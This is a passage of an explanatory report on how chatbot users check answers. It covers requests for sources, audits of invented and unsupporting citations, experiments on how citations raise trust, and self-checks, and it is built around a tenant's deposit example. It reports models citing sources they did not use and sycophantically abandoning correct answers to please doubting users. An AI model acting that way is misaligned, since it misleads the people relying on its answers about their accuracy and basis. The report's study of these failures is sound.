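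Participants in the German survey described slower changes. One recalled believing "almost naively" that ChatGPT would probably answer every question correctly, and another had "started to critically question things much more". One in five suggested that chatbots should consistently cite their sources. These people wanted references, but they may not have made a habit of asking for them.

The blind participants had more specific rules. One would ask about a colour several times, especially to tell black, grey and navy apart. Another would not rely on the app for measurements. Two people who had used Be My AI before the study still disagreed about whether to trust it to read text.

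People also make exceptions to their rules. Some who said they "always" verified answers accepted summaries without checking them. One participant, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, became alarmed on seeing the survey's example of a hallucination. A model can add or change things in a summary, even though summaries may seem safe because the user supplies the original.

Almost all of this evidence about how habits form is retrospective. People took the survey once and had to recall how their trust had changed. Someone who was always careful may remember a particular error as the cause, while someone who became careful gradually may not remember a cause. None of these studies includes observations of the same people before and after they first noticed an error.

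### New and experienced users

If people learn to check from experience, new users should check less than experienced ones. One blind participant, who was using this kind of visual assistant for the first time, said she had no problem trusting AI, "especially because of the results that I'm seeing". Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues connect this with earlier reports that people using such assistants accepted answers without checking until they learned the common errors. That pattern fits learning from experience, but the new evidence is a single participant, and the ten-day diary did not measure whether people checked more over time.

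Her remark also suggests how experience could make users less careful. Users who never check answers have fewer chances to learn that they should, because a wrong answer that sounds right looks to them like another success. Each apparent success may increase their trust.

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) made a much larger comparison, using Claude conversations from one week in February 2026. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to refine their work with Claude over several rounds, and less likely to hand over a task completely. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kinds of task, and about 4 points when it also controlled for model, type of use and country.

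This is some evidence that people get better at using a chatbot, but the report did not measure how often either group checked answers. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so a wrong answer that neither Claude nor the user noticed could count as a success. Working through several rounds gives users more chances to notice a mistake, though they may spend those rounds on style or layout.

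The comparison also can't show that experience caused the difference, because it covers different people at one point in time. Anthropic notes that early adopters may have been more skilled from the start. Like Anthropic's interviews, the comparison leaves out people who gave up on Claude, some of whom may have left because they checked its answers and found too many errors.

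## Asking the model for its sources

When the tenant asked where the 30-day rule came from, the chatbot cited a section of a housing statute. A model can produce a reference like that from memory, from a page it fetched before answering, or from a new search for something that fits what it has already said. The three replies may look the same, but they differ a good deal in how likely the statute is to exist and how it relates to the answer.

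### How a model produces a reference

A model without a search tool generates a reference the same way it generates any other text. It usually gets the format right, including surnames, a year, a title, and a journal or section number. It can often reproduce the details of a famous paper or statute too, but for an obscure one it tends to fill in plausible details, some of which may be real and others invented. The model also has no record of which documents it learned a fact from, so even if it gives a correct reference from memory, that document fits the claim but may not be where the model learned it.

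If the model searched before it answered, the text of the pages it found is part of the conversation, and the model can copy an address from that text. The link will nearly always be real, but it may not lead to the page the claim came from. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also tested models from the same four companies on 1,000 prompts. When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok searched the web, 14% to 53% of the claims in their answers matched a page that the search found but the answer did not cite.

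Models often answer without searching, so there is no page that the answer came from. On the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions, found that gpt-5.4-mini searched for only 50.3% of 380 requests. The answers it gave without searching averaged more than 1,300 characters and had no citations. If a user asks for the source of an answer like that, the model will give a reference from memory or the result of a new search.

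Suppose the model gave the tenant its first answer, 60 days, from memory and then searched for a source. Its query might be "landlord must return deposit within 60 days", and the results might include a law firm's page about another state, where the limit really is 60 days. The page is real and contains the number, but the model found it only after answering, so the answer wasn't based on it. Because the query contained the answer, the search favoured pages that agree with it. Searches for many other wrong answers about deposits would find a similar page, since the limit varies from place to place.

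A source found after the model has answered can still settle the question. If the tenant's city code sets a 30-day limit, the model's answer of 30 days is right however the model arrived at it. But the code doesn't support the rest of the reply, and a reader who believes the model worked from the code may assume that the other advice came from there too.

A model can answer from memory and then cite a source that agrees, which researchers call post-rationalisation. This can happen even when the source was in the conversation from the start. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that produces "Berlin" as the capital of Germany from memory and then cites a document containing the same answer. The document supports the answer, but the model did not get the answer from it.

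*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) showed that a model can change its citation without changing its answer. The researchers gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, five passages with each question and told it to cite one passage for every sentence. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. The researchers then added four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and repeated the question. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The test shows that citations can follow matching words, but it does not show directly where the answers came from.

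Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models use the passages they cite. They changed a fact, such as a date, to a false one in all the passages and asked the question again. A model that used the passages should give the false date, while a model that answered from memory should repeat the original. Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers the researchers could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers from memory still included a citation.

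The percentages may not apply to current chatbots, because they depended on how far the researchers moved the date and the models tested were much smaller. Readers probably face the same difficulty with current chatbots, though. In the experiment, the cited passage contradicted any answer the model gave from memory, so a reader who opened it could have noticed. In normal use, the passage would agree with the answer, and the reader couldn't tell from the page that the model hadn't used it.

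### Four tests of a citation

For most users, where an answer came from matters less than whether the source shows it to be right. That depends on whether the source exists, has authority on the question, is relevant, and supports the claim. For example, a chatbot might tell a tenant that the landlord must return the deposit within 30 days of the move, and cite a section of the city's housing code.

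| Test | What the tenant does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it exist? | Looks for the section on the city's website | Pass: the section is there |
| Is it authoritative? | Checks who published it and whether it is current | Pass: it is the city's own code, in the current version |
| Is it relevant? | Checks what the section deals with | Pass: it covers deposits on rented homes in the city |
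| Does it support the claim? | Reads the sentence that contains "30 days" | Fail: the landlord has 30 days to send a list of deductions, and 45 to return the money |

A tenant who only skimmed the section would see "deposit" and "30 days" close together and might take the answer as confirmed. On day 31 they would demand money that the landlord did not yet owe.

*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a real failure of this kind. In April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a 2018 journal article that Illingworth had co-written, and Claude wrote that the article proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The article analysed poems about environmental change from workshops with two community groups, and did not look at memory. The article and journal are both real, so a reader who checked only that would have missed the error. Illingworth says invented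 references have almost disappeared from their own use of AI since then, and the usual problem now is a summary that claims more than a real source does, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause.

A source's authority depends on the question. A tenants' forum is a weak source on the law but may be a good one on how a particular landlord behaves. The sources a user gets also depend on the chatbot. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2026) compared four chatbots on 100 claims about topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, and GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive topics. In data from Amani and colleagues, Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's.

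### What happened when 16 researchers asked for sources

Academics have more practice than most people at judging sources. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 11 PhD students and 5 postdocs in fields from law to data science. Each brought a research task they had already planned to do with a language model, such as finding literature, summarising a paper or choosing a method. They worked on it for 30 minutes while thinking aloud on a recorded video call, then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview. Most used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and the others used Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity. The researchers told participants that the study was about how people seek information and did not mention verification until the end, so participants had less reason than usual to check answers for show.

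How carefully participants checked answers depended on the task. Those looking for literature checked the suggested sources closely. Some of those who wanted ideas for a proposal did not, and one explained, "It's the idea that counts". People who asked for a summary of a paper they knew checked the points that seemed off, but they often accepted summaries of papers they had never read.

Participants went to the source when a claim clashed with what they knew, a bold statement had no reference, or the wording did not sound like the paper's authors. A tidy academic reference reassured one participant but made another suspicious, because ChatGPT had given that person "phantom references" before. Participants also weighed the effort of checking. Six noticed inaccuracies and let them pass, including one who saw that a summary had confused two versions of GPT-4 and decided it didn't matter for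 the task.

Six participants put off checking until they would need the information for a thesis, paper or other work. Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that this moment "may never come". Until then, the unchecked claim can shape what the researcher reads and believes.

The answers also tended to seem more relevant than they were. Many began with a paraphrase of the request, and the sources had fitting titles. One participant had to open a paper to find out that it had nothing to do with the question. Others reread their prompts for mistakes, when it was the model that had drifted from the request.

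Requests for sources worked best when participants used the reply as a list of things to look up. One participant said they asked Gemini for "the verifiable sources", found the papers on Google Scholar, read a little of each and looked up the author. Narrow questions about a known document also worked. Another participant asked whether a paper included a particular word and got what they needed. When the same participant uploaded a PDF for a summary, the model gave the page number of a quotation.

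In the clearest failure, a postdoc looking for earlier work in a very new research area asked the model for sources three times. The model gave invented references in academic style and repeated the same two links, which were only partly relevant. One reference was not on the page it linked to or on Google Scholar. There may have been little for the model to find, and asking again would not have changed that.

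Opening a source did not always help either. Some links were dead or led to the wrong page. Consensus, a tool for finding research, wrongly labelled a paper as a systematic review. One participant believed the label and discarded the paper because they did not want systematic reviews.

A successful check can also lead people to stop checking. One participant had received inaccurate quotations from ChatGPT before, so they looked up one of the four quotations in a summary. They found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, judged it correct and didn't check the other three. But the model had combined parts of two sentences into one quotation, and even an exact quotation would have been weak evidence about the others. If each quotation independently had a one in five chance of being wrong, the three unchecked ones would include at least one error about half the time.

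The study had 16 participants, who mostly used GPT-4o, so it cannot show how common any of this is. Newer models also invent fewer references. The researchers acknowledge that asking participants to think aloud misses quick decisions not to check.

### How often the cited source exists

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models without search in April and July 2026. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages, asked the models to supply it, and looked for the titles in four large indexes. The models named a nonexistent paper in more than half of their responses. When they named a real one with a working identifier, they got the author list wrong about half the time, typically by giving the right first author and inventing the others. Invented references like these are much rarer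 when a model can search.

The models released in 2026 did better but still invented 35.3% of their references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined 52.1% of the requests. It invented 21.3% of the references it did give. The task was probably harder than an ordinary request for a source, since 50 of the passages contained an invented reference when first published, and there may not be a real paper that fits each of them.

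Models do far better when they can see the records. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose references from a supplied list, and none invented more than 1.2% of its references on average in the first round.

Several audits cover chatbots with search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether links opened, and counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) asked chatbots for literature on eight research projects. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) had five tools search for articles on the "Spanish plume", a weather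 pattern. A published review had already identified 102 articles on it.

| Audit | Models | Search? | Sample | Invented | Other faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topaz and colleagues, September 2026 | 26 models from 2023–2026 | No | 24,518 responses | 55.4% | Only 14.9% correct in every detail |
| Rao and colleagues, April 2026 | 10 tools from 2024–2025 | Yes | About 23,000 links | 3–13% | 5–18% did not open (including invented links) |
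| Hell and colleagues, July 2026 | GPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini, mid-2025 | Yes | 701 references | 3% | 64% had a wrong detail |
| Amani and colleagues, September 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek | Yes | Real conversations and 1,000 prompts | 1–2% | Some dead links |
| Al Kalbani and colleagues, November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 5 literature searches | None | Wrong titles in two searches |

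The tasks and definitions differ too much for the table to show an exact trend, but the results go in the same direction. When Hell and colleagues repeated one of their eight projects with the newer ChatGPT Pro 5.5, they found no invented references and no wrong details.

Long reports may be more likely than short answers to include invented links. Rao and colleagues found that 10.7% of the links from "deep research" modes, which run many searches and write a report, were invented, compared with 4.8% from ordinary search. Most of that gap came from Google's tool, where 13.3% of links were invented, while the figure for OpenAI's was 3.5%. Some real pages never reach the archive, so a few links counted as invented may have been real.

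Automated audits can make bigger mistakes. An early version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to a source. The January 2026 version corrected that finding because the software had read the references from PDFs, where a lost space can break a real identifier and make it look invented.

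Software can also prevent many dead links. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool that tests links, the share of dead links in the models' final answers fell below 1%.

### How often the source supports the claim

Models do much worse when judged on whether the pages they cite support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (May 2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports, then had a language model compare each claim with the page it cited. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked, and 81% to 96% led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims, with GPT-5.4 at 48%.

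When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links stayed as good as before. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts from different pages when they have too many to combine.

The support rates are probably too low. If several sentences led up to one citation, the audit required the source to support all of them, though a writer may intend a citation only for the last. It also counted a claim as unsupported if the judging model's verdict was uncertain.

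An audit's results depend heavily on how it treats partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real sources from three open models in June 2026. It found that 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. In September 2026, *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models could back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. The quotations from Claude Opus 5 fully supported 37.8% of its claims and at least partly supported 99.7%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 73.5% and 99.8%. A partly supporting quotation might show that a drug works, for example, but not at the dose in the answer. In both studies, partial support was more common than outright mismatches, and it is harder for a reader to notice.

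Amani and colleagues found a similar gap in ordinary conversations, where the citation right after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. Other pages the model had cited or retrieved supported many of the remaining claims, but for at least 15% to 20% of claims, the researchers found no support in any cited or retrieved page. Those claims also scored lowest for factual accuracy, so a claim the model cannot source deserves extra suspicion.

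Al Kalbani and colleagues cite an older study of medical references (Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with search lacked support.

An AI model can quote an article exactly but misjudge how thoroughly it covers a topic. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full text of all 102 articles on the Spanish plume and asked for a supporting quotation from each. Every quotation from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 was word for word, while NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with uploaded documents, altered 7 of its 101. But all three often mistook a passing mention of the plume for an in-depth discussion. Claude Opus 5 misjudged 40% of the 84 passing mentions, NotebookLM 77% and GPT-5.6 Sol 79%. A user who asked these tools for articles about the plume would get accurate quotations from real articles, many of which contain little about it.

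### What a request for sources leaves to the reader

Many answers mention research or experts without a link, so asking for sources gives the reader something to open. With a current chatbot that searches the web, the tenant can expect the linked page to exist and to be about deposits. But the audits suggest that such links are common even when the page doesn't support the claim, so getting one should barely raise the tenant's confidence. If the model invents a reference, the claim is left without evidence, though it may still be true.

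The request is more useful if it asks for the exact sentence and where it appears. Illingworth's own prompt requires both for every number and factual statement, and has the model mark anything it cannot source as unverified. Illingworth warns that the model can also invent the quoted sentence, so the user still has to open the source. Checking a single figure takes about two minutes, or perhaps ten with some reading around it. The tenant can search the housing code for the quoted words and read the whole paragraph, which would show that the 30 days apply to the list of deductions.

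The tenant should also search for the rule without including the number. A search for the city's name and "deposit return deadline" can turn up a page that lists a 45-day deadline, while a search for "30 days" is less likely to.

Even a good source may not be the best one, because models cite the sources they can access. In the searches for articles on the Spanish plume, no tool found more than 42 of the 102 without a university library login. With one, GPT-5.6 Sol's count rose from 42 to 82 and Claude Opus 5's from 15 to 79. Most users have no such login, and the reply does not list the articles the model could not open.

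Finally, a claim can be wrong even if its citation passes all four tests, because the source may be wrong. One of the AI-written reviews of the Spanish plume described it as a warm, moist layer of air. Several published articles describe it that way too, but under the original definition the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. An expert on severe storms caught the mistake, but a reader who checked the citation could have found full support for it.

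## What citations do to users' trust

If the chatbot links to the city's housing code, the tenant can open the page and find the 45-day deadline. A tenant who doesn't open the link may still feel surer of the 30-day answer because it came with a source. So a citation can help readers find an error if the source contains the right information, but it can also reassure readers who never open it, regardless of what the source contains. Audits have found that many cited pages don't support the claim.

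### Trust in answers with random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) measured how much citations reassure users. They built a question-answering website and recruited 303 people online in March 2024. Participants typed in ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the site cut to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one per answer and others saw five. Each citation appeared as a small number, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the web address.

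Of the participants who saw citations, 110 got web addresses from a Google search on the text of the answer, so the addresses were likely to be on topic. The other 87 got addresses left over from earlier participants' unrelated questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation accounted for most of the increase, and the difference between one and five could be due to chance.

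Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, though less than relevant ones did. In their regression, the gain was 0.39 points for relevant citations and an implied 0.13 or so for random ones, which could easily be chance given the size of the groups. But participants could tell the two kinds apart only by moving the mouse over a citation, and they did that for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. In the other 90%, the two kinds looked identical. Participants who had uncovered a random address also didn't trust the next answers significantly less. Much of the gap between relevant and random citations is therefore probably a chance difference between the groups of people, and the combined gain of about 0.4 points is a better estimate for readers who don't check the citations. That estimate is still rough, because the analysis treats about 3,000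 ratings as independent although each person gave ten.

A much larger experiment supports the main result. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults AI-written answers from Google to nine questions on public affairs. Some participants saw the answers with reference links, some of which were broken, invalid or invented. Links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Whether the links were valid made no detectable difference.

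The gain may be smaller on divisive subjects. In *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), 66 Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative read screenshots of six ChatGPT answers on subjects such as abortion and gun laws, half of them with citations. The citations had no significant effect on trust, but participants rated the chatbot's competence about half a point higher on a seven-point scale when the answer fitted their political views than when it contradicted them. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a gain as small as the one on Ding and colleagues' website, and participants couldn't open the links in the screenshots. Li and Aral's results also suggest a smaller gain on divisive subjects, though, because only one of their five policy debates, the one about police oversight, showed a clear gain from references.

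### Does checking lower trust?

Ding and colleagues start from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not watching over them. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, doesn't stand beside the car during the repair. The researchers describe trust in this sense as "anti-monitoring". They expected citations to raise trust, because citations let users check the answer and look like an endorsement by someone else. They also expected people who checked the citations to trust the answer less.

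Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. This doesn't show that looking at the address lowered their trust, although the paper's abstract suggests it did by describing a decrease in trust when participants checked. Participants chose when to look, and they may have looked because they already doubted the answer, which is also what the anti-monitoring idea predicts. To find out whether looking lowers trust, the researchers would have had to pick at random which participants looked.

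Hovering the mouse over a citation is also a crude measure of checking, since it shows only the page's address. Of the participants who saw five citations, 58% hovered at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw only one. People may be more curious when there are more citations, but they are also more likely to hover over one by accident.

Clicks are also hard to interpret. Li and Aral found that people with more trust in the AI answers clicked on them more but spent less time on them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people check what they distrust. Some people probably clicked because they were interested in the subject.

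### When sources help readers reject wrong answers

Trust ratings don't measure whether people accept more wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured that in two studies in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In June 2024 they watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants could open ChatGPT's sources but not search the web themselves. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and participants accepted it in nine of those.

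Participants' comments pointed to three features of the responses: how fully ChatGPT explained the answer, whether it contradicted itself and whether it gave sources. One participant took a citation to mean "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source", although models sometimes cite sources they did not use.

The researchers then tested these features in an experiment with 308 US adults, registering their analysis plan in advance. Participants answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, and saw one prepared response to each from a fictional model called Theta. They didn't know that Theta was wrong half the time. Each response gave an answer, either alone or with an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

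| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

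Explanations made participants agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. However, chatbots usually give an explanation along with any sources. When Theta gave both, participants accepted about three quarters of the wrong answers, hardly fewer than when it gave neither.

Contradictions also led some people to reject an answer. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the responses that contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of the wrong responses with a consistent explanation. The three questions themselves may partly explain the difference,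 since the researchers did not choose where the contradictions occurred.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, so any benefit they got from the sources came without reading them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no sources. Participants again chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more doubtful or more careful to begin with. By these figures, participants rejected wrong answers that came with sources about 169 times, and only about 57 of those rejections followed a click. Some of the others will have been guesses.

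These results look better for citations than those of Ding and colleagues, but the two experiments agree where they measured similar things. In both experiments, sources reassured participants. Kim and colleagues' participants became more confident when Theta gave sources for a wrong answer. The favourable result is about whether people accepted right and wrong answers, which Ding and colleagues didn't measure.

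The sources also differed in quality. Kim and colleagues used real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one had a fair chance of spotting the mistake, whereas a reader who opened a random page could only have learned that the citation was bad. Kim and colleagues warn that useless or broken links could do harm by making a response look more trustworthy.

### Marking the doubtful quotations

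Readers might catch more errors if the display showed which citations to check. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 26 professionals from film, journalism, games and similar fields. Participants developed climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted from 162 research documents and numbered its citations. In one of two 20-minute tasks, software also compared each quotation with its source and underlined it in green for a close match, yellow for a partial one and red for a poor one. Clicking a quotation opened the document at the right passage.

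The warnings were mostly correct. The researchers checked all 84 quotations underlined in yellow or red and found 79 of them wrong, including 37 that the model had made up and 36 that it had attributed to the wrong source. They do not report checking the 1,256 underlined in green.

Participants moved the mouse over citations about six times as often when they had the colours, but 95% of those movements were over the coloured quotations, which the plain version didn't have. Movements over the numbered citations fell from 3.5 per person to about 1.2. The average number of documents opened rose from 1.8 to 2.6, though this could be chance. There is better evidence that the colours directed people's attention, since participants hovered more than three times as much over low-confidence quotations as over high-confidence ones.

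Trust also rose, from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7, although the same model wrote the quotations in both tasks. Some of that extra trust may be justified, because participants could now see which quotations to avoid. But a green underline shows only that the quoted words are in the document. If the chatbot quoted the housing code's "30 days" exactly, the tenant would see a green line under it, even though the code's sentence is about the list of deductions. A single session with 26 people can't show whether users would learn to tell an exact quotation from one that supports the answer.

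### How often people open the links

The lowest rate comes from ordinary browsing. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), by Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google puts above its results. Participants clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

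The researchers collected the search pages again in April and counted at most three cited links on each, so they probably missed some clicks. Clicking could have been common only if they missed a great many.

Searches that show summaries involve different kinds of query from those that don't, so comparing the two doesn't show that the summaries cause people to click less. Agarwal (2026) tested for a causal effect with a browser extension that removed the summaries for randomly chosen users. When summaries appeared, they reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%. According to ProMarket, more than 1,000 people took part in early 2026.

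People report far more clicking than this. In the 2026 Digital News Report, an international survey by the Reuters Institute at Oxford University, 42% of those who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original sources, according to Press Gazette. The figure was 56% in South Korea and 26% in Denmark. PPC Land gives the overall figure as 4%, apparently because it is a share of everyone surveyed. The Reuters Institute's podcast about the survey, *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 10% had used a chatbot for news in the past week, and 42% of 10% is about 4%.

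| Study | What it counted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits to pages with an AI Overview that led to a click on a cited source | About 1% |
| Ding and colleagues | Cited answers where the participant moved the mouse over a citation | 10% |
| Kim and colleagues, experiment | Responses with sources where the participant clicked on one | 26% |
| Kim and colleagues, think-aloud study | Cases with sources where the participant checked them | 64% |
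| Digital News Report | Chatbot news users who say they click through always or often | 42% |

The rate evidently depends on the setting. The 16 people who checked most often were thinking aloud on a video call with a researcher, while the Google users were at home and often wanted only a quick fact. The survey answers may also overstate how often people check, as with the people who said they "always" verify. None of these figures exactly matches the tenant's case. Someone who has just asked for a source is presumably more likely to open it than someone who got one unasked, but these studies don't show by how much.

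### Asking for a source and stopping there

People who ask a chatbot for a source don't always read it. Analyses of chat logs count "Which law says that?" as a check, but a tenant who asks this and gets three links might see that they look official and write to the landlord without opening any of them.

This tenant acted on a doubt, which is more than many users do. But a list of links the tenant hasn't opened is very weak evidence about the deadline. If the tenant reacts as people did in the experiments, the links will still make the 30-day answer seem somewhat more trustworthy. The tenant may then be more confident in a wrong answer than if they had never asked for sources.

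In the second half of Kim and colleagues' think-aloud sessions, participants answered the same questions again, this time with suggestions for follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or a step-by-step explanation. ChatGPT gave sources in 30 cases, up from 17. Participants changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. They gave seeing sources as one reason for feeling more confident. Much of that confidence was deserved, because most of ChatGPT's first answers had been right. But confidence also rose for reasons that had little to do with accuracy, such as receiving more information.

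Asking for sources can help even users who don't open them. The request may prompt the model to search the web and correct its answer. In two of the three cases where participants switched to the right answer, ChatGPT had switched too. Users can also learn something from the names of the sites. A list of three tenants' forums, for example, is a reason to look further.

A missing list of sources is a less useful sign of how accurate a chatbot is. In the experiment, 29 people said they had gone against Theta because it gave no sources. Yet in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), a test of six chatbots, Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but ranked third for accuracy, while GPT-5 cited them second most often and ranked fifth for accuracy.

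What the user does with the list is better evidence of care. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 45 people wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when a source contradicted it, which they could only have discovered by reading the source. The tenant could also check the housing code, though this would probably not appear in the chat log.

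## Asking the same model or another model to check an answer

A tenant who doubts the 30-day answer may ask the chatbot to review it (a self-check) or ask a different model the same question (a cross-check), because either is faster than spending several minutes looking up the housing code. Both checks can expose an error, but the reply is still generated text, and its value depends on what has changed since the first answer.

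### What each kind of check changes

A user can change the wording of the request, the context that the model processes, the model itself or the evidence available to it. Four common checks change different things:

| Check | Wording | Context | Model | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Are you sure?" | Signals doubt | Includes the first answer | Same | Same, unless the model searches |
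| "Find the error in this" | Implies that there is an error | Includes the first answer | Same | Same, unless the model searches |
| Original question in a new conversation | Same | Leaves out the first answer | Same | Same, unless the model searches |
| Original question to a different model | Same | Leaves out the first answer | Different | Different training, perhaps different search results |

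When a user asks a model to check its answer in the same conversation, the model generates its reply from text that includes the first answer, which makes it more likely to stand by that answer. But the user's doubt makes it more likely to change the answer. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. This is probably one cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when that makes its answer less accurate. A sycophantic model may give up a correct answer because the user seems unhappy with it.

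"Find the error in this" biases the model more strongly toward reporting an error, because following the instruction means naming one even if there is none. The request also directs the model to the details of the answer, but "Check each step and tell me whether they are all correct" does the same without implying that something is wrong.

A new conversation removes the first answer and the user's doubt from the context, unless a memory feature carries them over. The tenant also has to ask the question again without pasting in the old answer, which would put "30 days" back into the context. However, the model still has the same training, so it will probably repeat a false rule it has learned. A different model may not have learned that rule.

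New evidence can make a bigger difference than any of these. If asking "Are you sure?" prompts the chatbot to open the city's housing code, the tenant gets a source to read as well as the model's second opinion.

### What it means when a self-check finds a problem

In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, and 100 of them are wrong. A user asks the model to check each answer. It flags 60 of the 100 wrong answers as doubtful, but also 90 of the 900 right ones. Of the 150 flagged answers, 60 (40%) are wrong. Of the 850 unflagged answers, 40 (4.7%) are wrong.

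Now suppose a better model gets only 20 of 1,000 answers wrong, and its self-check flags right and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

| | Older model | Better model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 60 | 12 |
| Right answers flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 40% | 11% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 4.7% | 0.9% |

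The self-check is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in both columns, but about eight in nine flags from the better model are false alarms. A user who threw out every flagged answer would lose 98 right answers to remove 12 wrong ones. Looking up the 110 flagged answers makes more sense, since it would find 12 of the 20 errors.

The flag rates would probably change in practice. A better model may no longer make the mistakes that were easiest to spot, and its self-check would then catch a smaller share of those that remain.

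### How answers change when users push back

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, measured what happens to right and wrong answers when a user expresses doubt. They gave five models 2,511 maths word problems that had a solution and 2,600 that did not, for example because information was missing. After each answer, they continued the conversation in three separate versions. They asked "Are you sure?" in the first, whether the model was sure that its particular answer was correct in the second, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" in the third. None of the problems had 36 as the right answer.

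The table shows the results for problems with a solution. The ranges cover the three follow-up questions.

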